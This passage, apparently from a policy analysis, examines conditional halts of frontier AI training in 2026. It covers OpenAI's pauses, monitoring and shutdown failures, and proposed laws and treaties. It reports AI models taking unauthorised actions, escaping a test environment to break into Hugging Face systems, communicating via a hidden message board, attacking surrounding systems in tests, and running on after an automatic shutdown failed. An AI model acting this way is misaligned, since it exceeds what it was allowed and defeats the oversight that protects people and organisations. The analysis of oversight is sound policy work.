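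The legal risk was also easy to avoid. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, noted that SB 53 lets developers change their safety plans as needed, so OpenAI could have amended its plan before the release. California's attorney general can seek penalties, but the office would not say whether it was investigating. Even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's framework required safeguards before release, not a halt in training.

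### A limited release without a threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and gave selected organisations access so that they could fix flaws first. The decision did not depend on a threshold, and none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy concerns cyberattacks.

Outsiders could check the evidence in this case, because AISI ran the model on its cyber ranges. Anthropic seems to have kept developing the model, since AISI later tested a newer checkpoint. In June the company released a safer version, which its head of product management called "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

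### OpenAI's first interruptions

OpenAI's first interruption of 2026 halted staff use of a model but did not halt its training. During limited internal use, a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods took actions its users had not authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that can pause a session.

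OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published this account on 20 July. It did not say when the pause began or ended, so outsiders can't tell how long it lasted. A trigger based on OpenAI's existing tests would not have helped, because those tests had not captured the behaviour.

In July, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped all frontier model jobs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided job by job what could resume. The stop would have interrupted much of reinforcement learning, which often requires models to execute code. OpenAI took this step before it had found any model to be near Critical.

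OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. It later disclosed in its technical report on the incident that one of its teams had seen agents communicating through a message board on several occasions, including in late May. Contrary to early reports, some employees had known about the messages, but the team neither stopped the work nor told senior staff. A rule requiring teams to report any such discovery to senior staff could have interrupted the work about seven weeks earlier.

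OpenAI was also not monitoring the model involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring only the models that a developer considers dangerous has this weakness in general, because the decision to monitor depends on the same judgement that monitoring is supposed to correct.

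### The finding on Astra and the August pause

After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced the finding the next day and paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to a White House official quoted by Axios, OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

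OpenAI did more than its framework required, because the halt clause applies only once a model has reached Critical. However, it let Astra work that met the new security requirements continue, which fell short of what the clause would have demanded. Axios thought OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber capabilities.

On 18 August OpenAI announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, and the hold on its largest planned run. It also said a significant number of jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity remained paused. Safety and alignment jobs were the first to move to the more secure systems. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns.

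The timing suggests that the formal Critical finding did not trigger the two-week pause, though early test results may have contributed to it. OpenAI's post describes the pause in the past tense and says that smaller-scale training was under way. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, they began no later than 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. Outsiders could not easily establish this timing. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI "would pause" some training, as if the pause had not yet begun.

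### Why OpenAI said it had paused

OpenAI gave several explanations, and each would require different evidence before training resumed. Its post cited both the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary findings about Astra. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made the work more urgent. Altman gave a third reason when he told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

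| Stated reason | What would have to change before training resumed |
|---|---|
| The July incident | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Possible Critical capability | Safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Misalignment in unreleased models | Evidence that the models behave as intended |

An outsider could test much of the first, but OpenAI had published no Critical standard for the second, and no accepted measure exists for the third.

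OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experimental runs. It said it had restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, which best fits the first reason. On 1 September, it also published evidence about alignment. In a test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol spent 56 percent of trials trying to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task, while Astra never did this.

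The difference is large, but the post does not give the number of trials. If there were 100 independent trials, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. The evidence also comes from Astra, but the large run was for future versions of it. A result from a finished model is weak evidence of how its successor will behave halfway through a larger run.

The announcement of 1 September was also the first time OpenAI designated a model Critical. By then, the large run had been under way for four days. OpenAI's most explicit halt rule was therefore triggered after the pause had ended, and the company announced no new pause. It responded with safeguards and restricted access. Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced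 cyber abilities. It acknowledged that the limits would also hinder legitimate defensive work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

### Reactions to the August pause

Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner saw the pause as a positive sign and a possible model for later cases. She argued that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. Her argument supports a halt that ends when the developer meets a condition, but events in August showed that such a halt depends heavily on who decides whether the condition has been met.

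Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a real effort. Several of its senior safety staff had already left, and he thought more researchers would have done so if there had been no pause. But he told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on "how hard it is to verify alignment internally".

Others thought a pause would not be enough to fix the underlying problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, chief executive of the media company Every, said OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem seemed older and more widespread than they had first thought. The blogger thezvi took Altman's remark about misalignment as confirmation that security was not the main reason for slowing down. He inferred that either the problem extended beyond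 the models exposed to the agents' message board, or OpenAI had not reverted its other models.

Altman also said that OpenAI had moved a lot of compute to alignment research and monitoring. This may have been a sensible use of chips during a pause, but it would have made the pause harder to verify. Alignment research can include training, and monitors are models that need chips to run, so someone watching the power draw of OpenAI's data centres might have seen little change.

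### The September halt

OpenAI halted training again after a research model gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. The new halt covered training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools. It was broader than the August pause, which had allowed evaluations and smaller-scale training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the halt from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days.

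OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. If the alert had the highest priority, OpenAI missed its own 30-minute limit by about two hours.

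A delay of two and a half hours would hardly matter for a compute threshold. A run that uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day would perform about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, far less than the margin needed for weekly readings. The delay is much more serious for an incident trigger, because what matters is how much a model can do before it stops. Up to 2 hours and 48 minutes passed between the incident and the shutdown, more than half the time GPT-6.2 Astra later needed for its fastest break-in on AISI's hardest cyber range. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room's 35-second limit, about 260 times shorter than the two and a half hours the run continued after the alert.

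The failure also shows why a verifier should test a stop mechanism before anyone needs it. A document listing OpenAI's monitor, on-call staff and automatic shutdown would have been accurate before 20 September, but it would not have revealed the fault.

OpenAI said it would resume work once it had validated its fixes and completed further adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to break the safeguards. This was more specific than the August promise of more evidence of alignment, and a verifier could have repeated the tests. But according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company also said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the final judgement to OpenAI. The company expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

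The developer planned to start a fresh training run with improvements to alignment rather than continue training the model involved. This is a stronger measure than a pause, since a model that resumes from the same weights keeps whatever tendencies it has already learned. A verifier could check such a decision by comparing hashes of the old and new weights. The parties would also have to agree how far back the new run must start, because going back only a few checkpoints could preserve the problem.

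During the halt, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases. When it announced that training had resumed, it said that frontier training would now have no internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Inspectors could test this simple rule by examining the network.

### Who outside the company could check

Outsiders learned late of both the September halt and its end. The Associated Press story that KQED published dated the decision to halt to a few hours after the company disclosed other incidents on Friday, 25 September. If the halt began on 20 September, as OpenAI later said, the public did not know about it for the first five days. News of the restart took longer. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported it on 24 October, the day after OpenAI announced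 it. Someone relying on OpenAI's public statements could therefore have believed for about three weeks after 1 October that the halt was still in force.

The reasons for this may have been innocent, such as a gradual return to work or the time needed to prepare a public account. A company that halts voluntarily also isn't obliged to announce either date. But a rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have needed same-day notice of both.

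OpenAI's incident disclosures had gaps too. The company did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters reported the takeover, and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). Australian authorities did not hear about a separate June incident until September. These delays weaken any trigger that depends on developers to report their own incidents.

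Outsiders sometimes found evidence themselves. Transluce, an AI evaluation group, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. An incident can leave traces on other organisations' systems, where outsiders may find them, but a pause in training leaves none. The Reuters report also supports the case for whistleblower programmes, because employees supplied information that the company had not published.

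On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the rules cover a secure workplace on site, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Embedded assessors with access to the company's list of computing jobs could have seen which runs were active in August or September, but the pilot came too late for that.

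### Threshold, incident or judgement

The table compares what prompted each response and what actually stopped.

| Case | What prompted the response | What stopped | How long | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Threshold not ruled out | Nothing | – | Capabilities, through government testers |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Threshold not ruled out | Nothing | – | Published results and reasoning |
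| Gemini 2.5 models, 2025 | Alert thresholds reached | Nothing | – | Published results |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High threshold reached | Nothing | – | Published reasoning; the state could investigate |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Judgement about cyber capability | General release | About two months | Capabilities, through AISI |
| OpenAI's long-running model, by July 2026 | Incidents in internal use | Staff access | Not published | OpenAI's account |
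| OpenAI's research clusters, July 2026 | Incident | Frontier models in jobs with code or internet tools | Varied by job | The incident, through METR and Redwood Research |
| OpenAI's deployment models, by August 2026 | Incident and judgement | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks | OpenAI's account |
| Astra, 7 August 2026 | Critical threshold not ruled out | Work below the new security standard | Varied by job | Capabilities, if OpenAI gave testers access |
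| OpenAI's largest run, August 2026 | Incident, early findings and judgement | One planned run | Until 28 August | OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Incident | Training, evaluations and use with tools | 11 days | OpenAI's account |

Thresholds prompted five of these responses, but only the one on 7 August stopped work inside the company. Incidents stopped work sooner and more broadly. One reason is that an incident is hard to dispute once other people know about it. A company can spend weeks arguing whether a test score amounts to Critical, but it can't easily deny a break-in at another company.

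The September case comes closest to a trigger with a response set in advance. But OpenAI's 30-minute rule covered only the activity that set off the alert, so the wider halt was a judgement call.

Thresholds can still help. OpenAI announced its finding on Astra and restricted the work within a day, which would probably have taken longer if the company had first had to decide what level of capability was too dangerous. The framework also gave staff a reason to act before Astra had caused any known harm. A trigger based on incidents can't do that, because the damage may already be done when an incident happens.

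The threshold and the incident are also less separate than OpenAI first suggested. The company said in August and September that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. It later disclosed in its technical report that at least one model from the Astra class was involved in the July events, although not the version intended for release. If OpenAI knew this when it assessed Astra, the incident was evidence about the capability that the threshold was meant to detect. A commitment should therefore allow a verified incident to count toward a capability finding.

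### What rivals did

Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", ABC News reported. Anthropic did not pause training, saying its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. As far as is publicly known, neither Google nor Meta paused either.

Anthropic's record did not clearly justify its confidence. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, after someone accidentally gave them internet access. ABC News distinguished this from the OpenAI case, in which the models left a closed test. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in its cyber tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. Without the number of runs for each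 model, these counts can't show which company's models were safer, but they give no reason to think only OpenAI had a problem.

The contrast is weak evidence that a written commitment matters. OpenAI still had a halt clause and paused, while Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise in February and did not pause. But OpenAI had also suffered the more serious incident and was losing safety staff, either of which could explain the difference. Axios reports that in June Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development, so its conduct was consistent with its view that stopping alone could make the world less safe.

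A developer can pause briefly and still keep up with its competitors. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, despite pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks in between. It released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks later, despite the 11-day halt. The intervals might have been shorter without the pauses, and OpenAI said its new security work had caused great cost and delay to its research. But it still released two of the strongest models of the year, which rivals would need to explain if they cite competition as a reason not to pause even briefly.

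Pressure for a common rule grew after the September halt. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said developers who could not control their systems should shut down, and the US Senate was already investigating the July incident, according to TechSpot. By then, Altman had backed Amodei's call to slow development. Their agreement helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit, the obstacle Alaga and Schuett had stressed three years earlier. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for safety standards that all developers would share.

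## Laws and agreements that could bind developers to a trigger

A law or agreement can bind a developer to a conditional halt only if it names a trigger, lets someone outside the company see the measurement, and gives someone the power to order training to stop. As of early December 2026, no law in force does all three. SB 53 and the EU AI Act both set compute thresholds, but a developer that crosses one takes on reporting and safety duties and does not have to stop training.

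### What regulators can do today

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The law gives nobody the power to stop a training run. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour per H100, a run on 100,000 chips costs $250,000 an hour, so the maximum fine for one violation equals the cost of four hours of training.

SB 53 could still enforce a halt indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If OpenAI ignored its promise to halt development at the Critical level, the state could seek a penalty. But the law holds a company only to what it has chosen to promise. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, so the state now has less to enforce against it than against OpenAI. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

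The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the EU has been able to inspect models due for release there, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

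The EU AI Act barely covers training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be before the run ends. But the Commission's strongest sanction is to keep the model off the European market, which would have little effect on a developer that trains a model in the United States and uses it only for its own research. A US executive order of June 2026 concerns testing before release, when most of a model's training is over.

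### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 that would let the government shut down a model. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could act after any of four kinds of "covered incident":

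- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model's unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Three of the four can happen before anyone is hurt, compared with one of the four in SB 53. The last is so broad that, read literally, it covers a coding agent that cheats on a customer's task, which probably happens every day. The trigger would then nearly always be met, and the secretary would in effect decide when to use it. The main restraint is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

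The level of proof is low. The secretary has to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and "determine" that an incident has occurred, but doesn't need a court's approval. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and must obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from when the order is issued to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

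The bill has unusually strong verification requirements. The company must preserve the model's weights and logs and confirm that it has carried out the order. The secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. Over 30 days, that could reach $600 million, or 2 percent of the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

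However, the bill never mentions training. It lists stopping a model's output, cutting off users and shutting the model down. "Shut down" might include ending a training run, but a company could dispute that when a halt was needed. The bill also covers only companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so a rich developer with no product would be exempt.

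Another gap is that the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July incident at OpenAI began in a test, so OpenAI could claim the exclusion, while the government could answer that the test stopped being controlled once the models got out. The bill would not have covered the August finding on Astra, because a test result is not an incident.

### Anthropic's draft bill

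Anthropic's proposal sets a much higher threshold. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been showing members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

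Independent evaluators would supply the evidence. They would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. In that time, a training run that uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day would perform another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the case reached a judge.

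The word "imminent" matters more than either number. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability. A government with the same evidence would probably have lost in court under this draft, since failing to rule out a capability doesn't show that a disaster is imminent. The draft is also about blocking a model's release or use, so a developer could apparently keep training a model after a judge had blocked it.

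Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He thinks the draft would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite part of the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

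Six weeks later, in a November essay proposing five principles for legislation, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked for more than the draft contained. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he says the government should be able to block internal training as well as releases if they pose "an unacceptable risk to the public", a standard that is easier to meet than imminent risk. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model. Government agencies, or testers they license, would then examine the model.

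But Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely. In the same essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. No published trigger required this delay. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that the company described it as a precaution, not a response to a particular incident.

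### What the companies have agreed among themselves

The broadest agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, alongside the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the four "layers" that each company promises to set up:

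1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

The accord covers training, and its third layer is a kind of verification clause. But the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, not whether a model has crossed a threshold. The companies choose their own auditors, who report to the board. The accord sets no threshold and imposes no duty to stop. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was "a start".

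Earlier that month, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators could see a measurement when the company does, unlike an auditor who visits once a year, but they could only report what they saw. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

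On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's position in an essay calling for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. This has the structure of a conditional halt, with one condition for stopping and another for continuing. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes thought OpenAI's proposal amounted to having no limits at all.

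That may be too harsh, since the essay does favour perplexity as a common measure and ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki's earlier proposal included both elements.

### A treaty with a number

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Aaron Scher, published a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and check what they compute. The treaty would also outlaw research that leads toward superintelligence.

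Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP but five years to reach 10²⁴, so a legal unmonitored cluster would allow small experiments but not a forbidden run. Someone who secretly linked several such clusters could go faster, which is why the treaty also needs inspections and intelligence gathering.

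The limit is far below today's frontier. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 36 times as much compute as the treaty allows, so signing the treaty would halt frontier training at once, without waiting for a new sign of danger. The low limit could also cover distilled models. The small model in the same example, which learned from the large one's outputs, took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP including the compute used to generate its training data, so it would be illegal if data generation counted toward the limit.

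Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet. Talks between the United States and China have produced far less. Around a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Each country could learn of the other's incidents through the hotline, but neither would have the right to check on the other or demand a halt. Constantin reports that Altman asked the UN Security Council the same month for shared standards for frontier AI.

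| Instrument | Trigger | Who outside the company sees the measurement | Who can stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Compute, for reporting duties; the company's own thresholds | Nobody directly; the state gets reports | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, for safety duties | The Commission, if it inspects the model | Nobody; the Commission can restrict sales |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Four kinds of incident | Homeland Security, mainly after an incident | Homeland Security, if "shut down" covers training |
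| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of mass harm | Registered evaluators | Apparently nobody; a judge can block release or use |
| White House Accord | None | An auditor the company chooses | Nobody |
| Amodei's principles for legislation | "Unacceptable risk" | Embedded evaluators and licensed testers | The government |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Capability thresholds, without numbers | Not specified | Not specified |
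| Draft superintelligence treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitors from the coalition | The coalition's governments |

### Why bind developers at all

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise just before keeping it would hurt its business. A binding trigger would prevent this and spare a cautious developer from losing ground by stopping alone. OpenAI said that its September halt came "at a real competitive cost", and in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) it asked governments to set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop. Antitrust risk is another reason for a binding trigger. Amodei expects some forms of coordination between companies to need government support, and a company that follows a legal requirement has less to fear from an antitrust suit than one that makes a deal with its rivals.

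Supporters of the kill switch bill make a narrower argument. One of them, quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, said no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. The worry was reasonable, because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed two months after Lieu introduced the bill.

### Numbers that age

Lawfare objects that definitions written into bills may not fit tomorrow's models. The kill switch bill, for example, covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices. At $2.50 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation, $100 million buys about 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the price of compute halved, a developer could use about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the law applied. The compute threshold would rise, when it ought to fall as better algorithms make each operation more productive.

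Lieu's bill addresses most of the objection by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions every year. Lehane likewise wants national rules that can evolve with the technology. But the bill also shifts power from Congress to an official who could raise a threshold under pressure from industry. A law could limit that risk by letting the official lower a threshold quickly but requiring a vote to raise it.

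### Rivals abroad

Amodei rejects a pause mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei supports three bills for this purpose, including the Chip Security Act.

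Whether a national trigger works depends on how long a halt lasts. OpenAI's two pauses came to 25 days in total. Even if every day of a halt took a full day off the American lead, which the AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months, 25 days would use up between a tenth and a fifth of it. The United States could therefore halt for a few weeks and keep most of its lead. It might not if the halt had to last until researchers could show that superintelligence is safe. Lifland thinks that would take many years, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and resume as slowly as it could if negotiations failed.

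Amodo argues that verification would let the two countries slow down without trusting each other, as it did for nuclear weapons. The comparison suggests that this could work in principle, but much of the equipment for AI is still at the pilot stage.

### Who holds the switch

A government that can stop a training run can also use that power against a company it dislikes. The kill switch bill is more open to this misuse than Anthropic's draft, because the secretary acts before a court reviews the order. Amodei proposes a "well-defined administrative process" that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but would still rather give the government this power than leave the decision to the companies.

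Lehane responds to the objection by arguing that public standards and independent checks would spread power more widely, because frontier developers now largely set their own rules. He is right that the present arrangement also concentrates power. But OpenAI has an interest in saying that regulation and competition go together, and an executive branch that can order a shutdown is not an independent check.

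This danger is greater when the trigger is vague. An official who can halt training because a model pursued an "unintended goal" can find a reason to halt almost any developer. A published compute limit leaves much less room for abuse, although it may stop the wrong run. For vaguer triggers, a law could allow a short emergency halt and require a judge to approve any extension. The government could then act on uncertain evidence for a few days, but would need better evidence to continue the halt for months.
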